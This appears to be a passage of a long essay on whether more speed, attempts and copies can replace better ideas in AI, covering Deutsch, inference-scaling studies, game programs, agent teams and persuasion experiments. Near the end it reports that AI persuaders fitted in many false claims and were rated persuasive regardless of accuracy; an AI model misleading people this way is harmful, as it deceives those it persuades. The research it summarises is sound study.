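Carrying out steps is different from understanding them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A commenter under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that if anything understands Chinese here, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. The commenter also imagines going back to teach the mathematics of semiconductors to the small child he once was. The child could have learned to perform every operation on the symbols, but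 he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and if he forgot a step, he couldn't have worked it out again.

The symbols come out the same either way only if the person already has the right program, and an argument based only on outcomes doesn't explain where she gets it. Deutsch told Pinker much the same thing, that a universal machine comes with almost none of the knowledge it needs and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to write the program. Trying every possible program in turn won't work because there are too many. Even at 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters, there are roughly $2^{300} \approx 10^{90}$ candidates, ten billion times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

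The other problem is time. Suppose a language model does 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes, which is about right for a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers. A person who did one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need 63,000 years to work out the first token of the answer. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, makes this objection in general terms in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He points out that all computation is equivalent only if you have unlimited time and memory, and that in the real world time can be a matter of life and death. He goes on to claim that only something like living brain tissue could think in a very human-like way. That doesn't follow, since the objection only shows that the hardware must be fast enough.

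Deutsch replies that people can use computers instead of pencils. In *David Deutsch*, another podcast interview, he told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubted this would be easy. A person with a very fast computer still has to read the results at a few hundred words a minute.

Deutsch also accepts that some problems are too big for any speed-up. He mentions the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of towns. With 30 towns there are about $4.4 \times 10^{30}$ possible trips. At Deep Blue's rate of 200 million a second, checking them all would take 700 trillion years. But in 1962 mathematicians published a method that avoids most of this work. For any group of towns and any last town in the group, it keeps only the shortest path and discards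 the rest, since a longer path can't be part of the best trip. This takes roughly

$$30^2 \times 2^{30} \approx 970 \text{ billion steps},$$

or about 80 minutes at the same rate.

Both methods find the same trip, so in principle they differ only in speed and memory, and quality reduces to speed. In practice, you would need a computer about five billion billion times faster to make up for not having the better idea, so relying on speed alone would not produce an answer this century.

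### Universal explainers

Deutsch also claims that people are universal explainers, meaning they can come to understand anything that anyone can understand. His argument needs more than computation because a chess program also runs on a universal computer and explains nothing.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch defends this view against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if we only lack speed and memory, computers can supply them. He argues that if we lack something no amount of computing could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

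This leaves out a third possibility, that the world is explicable but not to every mind. Quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees will never understand it. Deutsch can answer that humans made a jump to universality and chimpanzees didn't, but whether we made that jump is what's disputed. The claim that we did is also hard to check because, as another commenter on the same page points out, nobody can give an example of an idea that humans can't have. The best evidence for Deutsch's view is probably that people have understood things like quantum theory, since nothing in our ancestors' lives required it.

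Patel objected that people differ too much for this to be true of everybody. He cited a literacy survey in which over a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level, where people can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such differences are in software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. He gave the example of relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests differences in hardware. Deutsch thought some unidentified trait might lead parents to treat both twins alike, but Patel's explanation seems simpler.

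Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, people could still fall far behind an AI system. His claim is about what people could eventually understand, not how long it would take. If a system finds in a week an explanation that would take people two centuries, it has a very large lead, even though people could eventually find the explanation too.

Deutsch doubts that numbers would help much either. When Joel Hellermark, interviewing him for Sana, asked whether a billion minds as good as his would be a massive advantage, Deutsch said that having two might be. He cited the law of comparative advantage, the economic principle that people gain from trade by being different, and argued that copies of one mind would all want the same job. His argument seems wrong about output. Two identical bakers have little reason to trade with each other, but they still bake twice as much bread as one. Copies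 of a mind could also work on different problems.

Another reason for Deutsch's doubt is that an artificial general intelligence would be a person. It would have rights, own the computer it ran on, and not usually want to clone itself. This doesn't apply to language models. He finds them very useful and writes about twice as fast with them, but he thinks they are developing in "almost the opposite" direction from general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation in September 2025 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the long-standing problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having*, Deutsch would change his mind if the model could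 also explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution. He asks for the explanation because he thinks choosing what to work on is the main part of human thinking.

### How people got ahead of other apes

Humans are the only animals known to have become scientists, which raises the question of whether our ancestors got ahead through quantity or through something new. They might have had bigger brains, acquired a new ability, or accumulated knowledge.

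A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If it is otherwise much the same, then the extra size alone may have produced human concepts, and larger AI models might develop new concepts in a similar way. But brain size can't explain why farming began when it did, because people with much the same brains as ours had already existed for about 200,000 years.

Accumulated knowledge fits the timing much better, but it doesn't explain why other apes failed to accumulate a comparable amount, or why they gain so little from ours. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never learned to talk, partly because of her vocal tract. One chimpanzee isn't much evidence, but contact with human culture clearly wasn't enough.

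Deutsch thinks the missing ability was working out what other people are trying to do. He told Sana that an ape can copy a movement but can't copy behaviour with a complex purpose. Somebody who grasps the purpose needs only a few demonstrations and can fill in the rest. He thinks *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals must have had this ability too, because their technology had too many interdependent parts to have come from genes alone.

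He then has to explain why so little happened for hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps up to two million. His answer, which he admits is unorthodox, is that creativity evolved for learning from other people, so our ancestors used it to work out what others were doing and wanted. They could have wondered how to make a campfire last longer, but they very rarely did. This would explain the delay, but we have no record of what *Homo erectus* thought about.

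Deutsch gives brain size a small role. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody could rewire it neuron by neuron, because people use only a little of their memory at a time. But he also said that our ancestors' memory capacity grew quickly once they had culture to learn, which suggests that the extra memory was useful.

The most plausible explanation seems to combine a new ability with accumulated knowledge, and the ability may have needed a bigger brain. In that case, both sides of the argument about AI are partly right. More exposure to culture did little for Gua, who lacked the ability, but once people had it, most of their later gains came from having more people, more time and better records. The comparison with apes therefore suggests that quantity could take an AI system a long way if the system already has whatever Gua lacked.

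Language models have at least taken in far more of human culture than she did, but people disagree about whether they do it the way we do. Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-president and the other interviewer for Sana, argued that engineers roughly copied the biological neuron and got similar results, so the simplest explanation is that the models do what we do. Deutsch answered that they don't do it at all.

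### Is there a single scale?

Kelly, like the pluralists who refuse to rank desert ants against forest animals, thinks that intelligence has no single scale, so the whole discussion rests on a mistake. He compares such a scale to the old ladder of evolution, which biologists have abandoned and which put fish below reptiles and humans at the top. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than us at most other things. He therefore calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept and expects AI systems to be different from us without being above us.

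He also expects trade-offs, because a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, so no one system will do everything better than we do. Pinker made a similar point to Deutsch in the conversation that Walker published. Deutsch answered that fifty years ago the electronics in a washing machine could do nothing except run it, but his now contains a general-purpose computer, because that became cheaper than building a special circuit. Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on it. Both are right, since a general machine can be worse at every task than a machine built for that task and still replace most specialised machines.

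Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale of intelligence. This is also a problem for people who say that AI needs "better concepts", since one mind's concepts could be better for chemistry and worse for politics. But we can compare impact without such a scale. Kelly notes that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can. Tractors still replaced horses on farms without anyone having to decide which was better overall.

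Such comparisons need a specific outcome, such as who wins a contract or who proves a theorem first, and a system could be ahead on one outcome and behind on another. They are easiest to make once the outcome is known, because predicting who will win still requires knowing which abilities the outcome depends on and how strong each side is in them.

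## How far more attempts and more copies can replace better ideas

When a task has a recognisable right answer, such as the combination of a safe, we can calculate how much an extra attempt helps. This depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed and how reliably somebody can recognise a success.

### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a system solves a problem with probability $p$ each time it tries, and its attempts don't affect one another. It fails once with probability $1-p$, and fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$. Coverage, the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts is correct, is therefore

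$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

When $p$ is small, coverage reaches one half after about $0.693/p$ attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Vinge's dog is in the bottom row. In the rows where success is rare but possible, doubling the number of attempts helps about as much as doubling the chance that each one succeeds. A thousand times as many attempts can therefore replace an idea that makes each attempt a thousand times likelier to succeed, for anyone who can afford them. If each attempt costs one cent and has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a 50% chance of at least one success costs about $7,000, which is cheap for a valuable discovery. If the chance per attempt is one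 in a trillion, it costs about $7 billion.

Extra attempts help far more when the system can check its progress along the way. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and the system gets each step right one time in ten. If it only learns at the end whether the whole solution works, its chance per attempt is one in ten billion, and it needs about seven billion attempts for an even chance of success. If it can check each step before moving on, it needs ten tries per step on average, or about 100 in total. But somebody has to find a way to divide the problem into steps that can be checked separately, and that may be the better idea that the extra attempts were supposed to replace.

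### Thousands of attempts by weak models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated attempts helped language models that newer ones have since far surpassed. One benchmark they used, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real faults reported in open-source software, and a repair counts as successful if it passes the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time repaired 43% with a single attempt.

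Five attempts with the DeepSeek model repaired more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, and cost less than a third as much.

The smallest models gained the most. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of school competition mathematics problems on the first attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses, because an attempt counted as correct if its final answer was right, and many of the answers are small whole numbers. A correct program for a coding competition is much harder to guess. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of a set of these programming problems within 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

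This doesn't prove that the Pythia models' chance was zero. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts will fail 10,000 times in a row about 90% of the time. So someone whose system keeps failing can't easily tell whether it needs more attempts or will never succeed.

Another mistake is to put a model's average score into the coverage formula. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this always overestimates coverage when the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt on half the problems in a test and a 0.02% chance on the other half. With 100 attempts per problem, it will solve almost all of the easier half and about 2% of the harder half, or 51% overall. But its average score with one attempt is about 10%, and the formula for $p = 0.1$ predicts that 100 attempts will solve practically everything.

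Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this to explain a puzzle in the earlier results. On any one problem, the chance of having failed every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Over a whole set of problems, the share still unsolved often falls much more slowly, following a power law, roughly

$$\text{share unsolved} \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

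where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. The explanation is that the easy problems drop out quickly and the very hard ones remain. If a model's chances on different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $b$ is 1, and twice as many attempts halve the share unsolved. If $b$ is 0.3, halving it takes ten times as many attempts. So the returns to extra attempts depend largely on how many nearly impossible problems a test contains, and a few easy tests can make brute force look better than it is.

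Training can also make a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends measuring success after both 1 and 256 attempts, because training on tasks with checkable results can move the two in opposite directions. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 60% but lowers the other to zero. The average score on the first attempt rises from 10% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one can solve only one. A developer who measured only first attempts would see the improvement but miss that the model had stopped trying an approach that sometimes worked.

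### The best of many

Plenty of tasks have no single right answer, only better and worse ones. Suppose someone draws $N$ options at random and keeps the best. We can place every possible option on a line from worst to best. The $N$ options then cut the line into $N+1$ gaps, which are equally long on average, and only one gap lies above the best option. So the best of $N$ options lies, on average, in the top

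$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

of all the possibilities. In terms of Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, this is about $\log_2(N+1)$ bits. Seven options are worth 3 bits and fifteen are worth 4, so each doubling buys about one more bit. A thousand options are worth about 10 bits, a million about 20 and a billion about 30.

Bits measure how an option ranks, which can be very different from how good it is. If men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 176 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 1,000 random men will be about 199 cm tall, and the tallest of a million about 210 cm. Searching a thousand times as many men adds about 11 cm. A larger search helps more when a few options are vastly better than the rest, as with investments in new companies.

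In the same example, a better idea can replace many draws. The average NBA basketball player is also about 199 cm tall, so someone who thinks of looking in the NBA does as well with one draw as someone drawing at random does with a thousand. Matching the league's tallest player would take many millions of random draws.

### Recognising a right answer

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is best, or which is correct. Suppose instead that a verifier (any procedure that tells a right answer from a wrong one) accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a share $p$ are correct and pass, and a share $(1-p)f$ are wrong and pass anyway. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

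$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more attempts can't raise the result. With $p = 0.001$ and a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers, only about 9% of the accepted answers are correct. A system that stops at the first accepted answer will make about 91 attempts on average, and its answer will be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

| Chance of success per attempt | Verifier passes 1% of wrong answers | Passes 0.1% | Passes 0.01% |
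|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The same verifier that works almost perfectly for a system that is right half the time is nearly useless for one that is right once in a thousand attempts. So unless the verifier is extremely good, more attempts are a poor substitute for ability in weak systems, which need them most. A program that checks formal proofs can remove this limit by bringing $f$, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, to zero. Verifiers that wrongly reject some correct answers do less harm, since the system can usually make up for it by trying again.

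Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this limit in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short programming exercises, in which each exercise comes with a few tests of whether a program works. Other researchers had extended both sets with many more tests. They treated the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models failed the extended tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

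Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs. That may be true, but the formula predicts a difference even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass the tests, because a weaker model writes fewer correct programs. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, so better tests would have removed much of it.

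They also asked how many attempts a user should allow if computation is free but wrong programs do damage. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one that passed as a loss of up to 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. Later attempts are less reliable because some problems are harder than others, although the formula gives the eleventh attempt the same reliability as the first. If half the problems have $p = 0.5$ and the other half have $p = 0.001$, a problem still unsolved after ten attempts is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and an answer that finally passes is probably wrong.

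One remedy is to use some of the extra processing to check answers. If two verifiers each pass 1% of wrong answers and make their mistakes independently, only 0.01% of wrong answers get past both, and the 9% in the example rises to 91%. Running the same verifier twice helps much less if it makes the same mistakes both times. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a method for dividing computation between producing and checking answers that accounts for these repeated mistakes. Copies of one model that check one another's work have the same problem, because a wrong argument that convinces the copy that wrote it is likely to convince the others.

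When there is no verifier, a system can attempt a problem many times and choose the most common answer. If each attempt is right more than half the time and the attempts are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of attempts grows. On harder problems, the most common answer can be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. With five attempts the correct answer may win by luck, but with 5,000 that wrong answer will almost certainly win. Bay and Yearick conclude that the most common answer usually stops changing within a few dozen attempts, after which more attempts only use more computation or make a wrong result more certain.

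More attempts can raise coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, much more than they raise the accuracy of the answers the system chooses. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, one model's coverage on mathematics problems rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When the system had to choose an answer by voting or by using another model trained to score answers, its accuracy rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. A newer test, in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Going from 8 to 16 attempts on hard geometry problems raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. The extra attempts produced correct answers to dozens more problems, but the system did not select them.

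### Trading practice for search

Board games have a perfect verifier, since the rules determine who has won, so they are a good place to measure how much search can replace knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines the two. Given a position, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then follows those moves several turns ahead and usually finds a better choice than the network's first suggestion. During training the program plays against itself, and the network learns to imitate the search's choices. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats. As a result, the network can suggest at once moves that previously took a search to find.

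In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far more training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero with different amounts of computation and let them search between 1 and 512 positions before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, a version trained with ten times as much computation could play as well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of one position per move.

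So a program with a tenth of the training can keep up by searching fifteen times as much, but it has to do so at every move of every game, while its rival does the extra training only once. There is also a limit to how much training search can replace, because each network's gains from additional search eventually levelled off. Training and search are both kinds of processing. Somebody who thinks training produces better concepts will read the result as a measure of how much extra search can make up for worse ones, at least in Hex, while somebody who doesn't will read it as showing that computation is useful whether it goes into training or search.

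Jones also found that a Hex program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. A crude model gives nearly the same figure. One player draws 200 random numbers, the other draws 100, and whoever has the highest number wins. The highest of the 300 is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. If this model is right, a Hex program in effect chooses the best from a pool of random strategies. Jones says the match may be a coincidence, and it isn't exact. His fitted curve implies that twice the computation wins about 70% of games and ten times wins about 95%, whereas the model gives 67% and 91%.

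He had also wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might have meant that a program had achieved a key insight, but it rose smoothly. A smooth average doesn't rule out insights, since many small ones would produce the same curve, and Hex has very simple rules.

### From Deep Blue to chess without search

Since 1997, chess programs have come to rely much more on knowledge and less on search. The table compares how many positions different players examine when choosing a move, assuming three minutes per move for those that search.

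| Player | Positions per move |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 36 billion |
| AlphaZero (2017) | about 14 million |
| Kasparov | about 540 |
| Network without search (2024) | about 30 |

AlphaZero played chess far better than Deep Blue, although Deep Blue examined some 2,500 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero's 80,000 or so. AlphaZero did much more arithmetic on each position, so the difference in total computation was smaller. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that never looks ahead. It scores each legal move once, usually about 30 of them, and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people.

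The network and AlphaZero both depended on an enormous amount of search, mostly done before the game. The researchers trained the network on about 15 billion scores from Stockfish, a chess program that relies on search, and AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself before it met an opponent. Someone who watched only the games would have concluded that these programs played from understanding, even though someone who watched only the training would have called it brute force.

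Experiments can help show whether the result includes anything that deserves the name "concept". *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for patterns in how AlphaZero's network represents chess positions, and kept those that another AI system could learn and that were missing from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions, together with part of AlphaZero's search. All four did better on test positions afterwards than before.

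Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with positions of this kind. But if the result holds up, it counts against the claim that processing can never produce new ideas, because AlphaZero started with the rules and no human games and ended up with ideas that were new to some of the best players alive. The result also weakly supports Deutsch's view that people can understand whatever a machine discovers, although the researchers chose concepts they thought could be taught.

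Go provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. KataGo, an open-source program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human level, even though amateurs could beat it. It won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late to save the stones. Giving KataGo much more time to search made the trick less reliable but didn't stop it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

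A human player who knows what it means to surround a group of stones can apply this to a ring as easily as to any other shape. KataGo had apparently learned something narrower, which worked on the shapes that came up in games against itself. Very few of those games would have contained such a ring, since a sensible opponent has better moves to play than building around one. Retraining on examples helped against the original trick, but the researchers then found new versions of it.

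A chess or Go program that plays millions of games against itself can discover good ideas about the situations that arise in those games, including ideas no human has had. But it learns much less about situations that almost never arise, and its strength elsewhere doesn't reveal this weakness. How much the weakness matters in practice depends partly on whether anyone is looking for it. KataGo, for example, would still beat nearly everybody who played normally.

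### The whole world against Kasparov

A search program considers many moves, but it is one player. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Anyone could take part, and the players voted on each of Black's moves, one move a day. Four young chess players recommended moves, a group of Russian grandmasters published analysis, and many of the voters used chess programs. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He said he had spent more time analysing it than any other game.

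Having many voters had not been enough three years earlier, when the former world champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat a team that played in the same way. The 1999 team did much better because it was organised. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers and then fifteen years old, kept a running record of everyone's suggestions and the replies that refuted them, so people could build on one another's work instead of repeating it. Her recommendation won every vote from the 10th move to the 50th. Nobody had played the 10th move in any recorded game, and it gave Kasparov serious trouble.

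The way they lost illustrates the difference between coverage and choosing. Computers later proved that the position, with seven pieces left on the board, was a draw if both sides played correctly. At move 54, three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters chose Krush's, the only recommendation that lost. They had been right to trust her for most of the game, but they had no way to check whether she was right this time.

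This was only one game, and Kasparov had helpers and the unfair advantage of reading the team's public discussion. Still, tens of thousands of people, including several grandmasters, together played about as well as one exceptional person. Another 50,000 amateurs would probably have added very little, since the team already had more suggestions than it could evaluate.

### Teams of agents

Copies of a language model can pass messages much faster than 50,000 chess players, which might help them work together better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In *independent* teams, the agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. *Centralised* teams have a coordinator that hands out the work and checks it. In *decentralised* teams, all the agents discuss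 the task. *Hybrid* teams have a coordinator and some discussion. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from the second half of 2025, and gave each team the same total amount of computing as a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
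| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |

The table overstates the benefit of using teams because it shows the best kind of team for each task, chosen after the results were known. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, using a team lowered performance by a relative 0.3%, which is almost no change. But the results ranged from an 80.8% improvement in financial analysis to a 70% decline for independent teams in Minecraft.

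The reason for the difference is fairly clear from the agents' records. A question about a company divides naturally into parts, so one agent can read its official filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations. A single agent with the same budget tended to look at these in turn and not get far with any of them. In Minecraft, players make objects out of materials, and each step changes which materials are left. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object in three turns. The teams split these steps among different agents, then used much of their budget telling one another about them.

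Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense, since a good agent leaves less to improve and the team still has to use processing on messages. The rule is only rough, because the office tasks are an exception in their own results and their statistical model accounts for less than half of the variation in performance.

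Kim and colleagues report that independent teams of agents amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they don't mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes. When Kim and colleagues compare how many tasks go wrong, teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. A coordinator that checks the work does seem to help.

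Teams also seem poorly suited to reasoning through a chain of facts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did at least as well as teams when both had the same number of tokens to think with. Part of the explanation is mathematical. Each time an agent passes on a summary of what it has read, the summary can lose information about the question but can't add any. According to the paper, teams should do better when a single agent can't make good use of a long or messy text, which is common when there is a lot to read.

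These experiments divide a fixed budget among several agents, so they don't test the effect of adding copies that each have a full budget. If an owner can afford 100 such copies and runs them all on the same problem, this amounts to 100 attempts, and the coverage formula applies. If the copies work on 100 unrelated problems, they do 100 times as much work. The copies don't need to communicate in either case.

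Coordination becomes the difficulty when the parts of a job depend on one another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The paper lists researchers' explanations for the limits of large groups of agents: the agents repeat one another's work, are too alike, and take too much effort to coordinate. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, with up to nine agents, the number of turns a team needed roughly tripled each time its size doubled.

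Coordination gets harder partly because the number of possible conversations grows faster than the team. If every agent may need to talk to every other, a team of 10 has 45 possible conversations and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. Putting one agent in charge of the other 999 reduces this to 999, but then everything the team learns has to pass through that agent's context window. A window of a million tokens has room for only about 750 words from each worker.

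## Where current systems outperform people, and whether quantity explains it

Researchers can measure what search adds to a chess or Hex program by varying how much it searches. Comparisons between AI systems and people are usually less informative. They show that the AI did better and worked many times faster, but not whether its speed explains the result. The best exception is research on persuasion, where experimenters slowed the AI down to test this.

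### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had leading language models and several groups of people argue for the same ten British policy proposals. Each participant rated a proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine. A persuader's effect was how much more the ratings shifted than they did among participants who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

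The human side was strong. The selected amateurs were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They picked the proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

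| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 |
| Selected amateurs (87) | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So the researchers added a condition in which the AI had to wait 92 seconds on average and keep its replies to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

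This is unusually direct evidence that throughput can produce a lead over experts. It also fits the premise that the AI has to do each step about as well as people do, since the AI argued as well as some of the world's best debaters at human pace. Writing five times as much would presumably not make a bad debater more persuasive.

The researchers changed speed and length together, though, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered. The people also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, restrictions that a real campaign wouldn't face. A campaign office with a library of prepared answers, or five debaters sharing one account, might close part of the gap.

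### More claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. It made about 37 claims per conversation without limits and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

That relationship is strong, but the number of claims doesn't seem to explain everything. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to about five. The slowed-down AI therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or gained something from arguments that contained no checkable facts.

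The returns from making more claims also diminish quickly. The unlimited AI made about eight times as many claims as the coached debaters but shifted people's views only 1.4 times as far.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims help. Each claim may add a little, a long list may simply make the case look strong, or more claims may make it more likely that one of them is the argument this particular reader finds convincing. The third would be another case of coverage, with the reader acting as the verifier. But the reader only tests whether a claim is convincing. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

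*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already linked persuasion to the density of claims in a much larger study without human persuaders. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the messages to the participant added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used.

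Overall, about 81% of the claims were more true than false, but making more claims made the models less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and the accurate share dropped from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims rather than a source of persuasion, because in one condition the researchers told a model to make things up, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

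The same study also tested choosing among many attempts. At each turn, a small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger model. Leading models gained well under a point on average, possibly because their replies were too alike for the choice to matter. So in persuasion, too, extra attempts helped a weak model most, and only because the second model could pick out the better replies.

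### Donations, and what lasts

Changing someone's opinion in a survey is easier than getting them to donate money. In their last experiment, the 2026 team gave each participant a £1 bonus and had either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers ask for a donation to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had talked about something else, participants gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and 21p more after talking to the AI.

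Nobody slowed the AI down in this experiment, so the cause of the result is unclear. The explanation for opinions may not carry over, because earlier work by some of the same researchers found that conversations packed with information did less to get people to take political action. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, which isn't obviously a matter of quantity.

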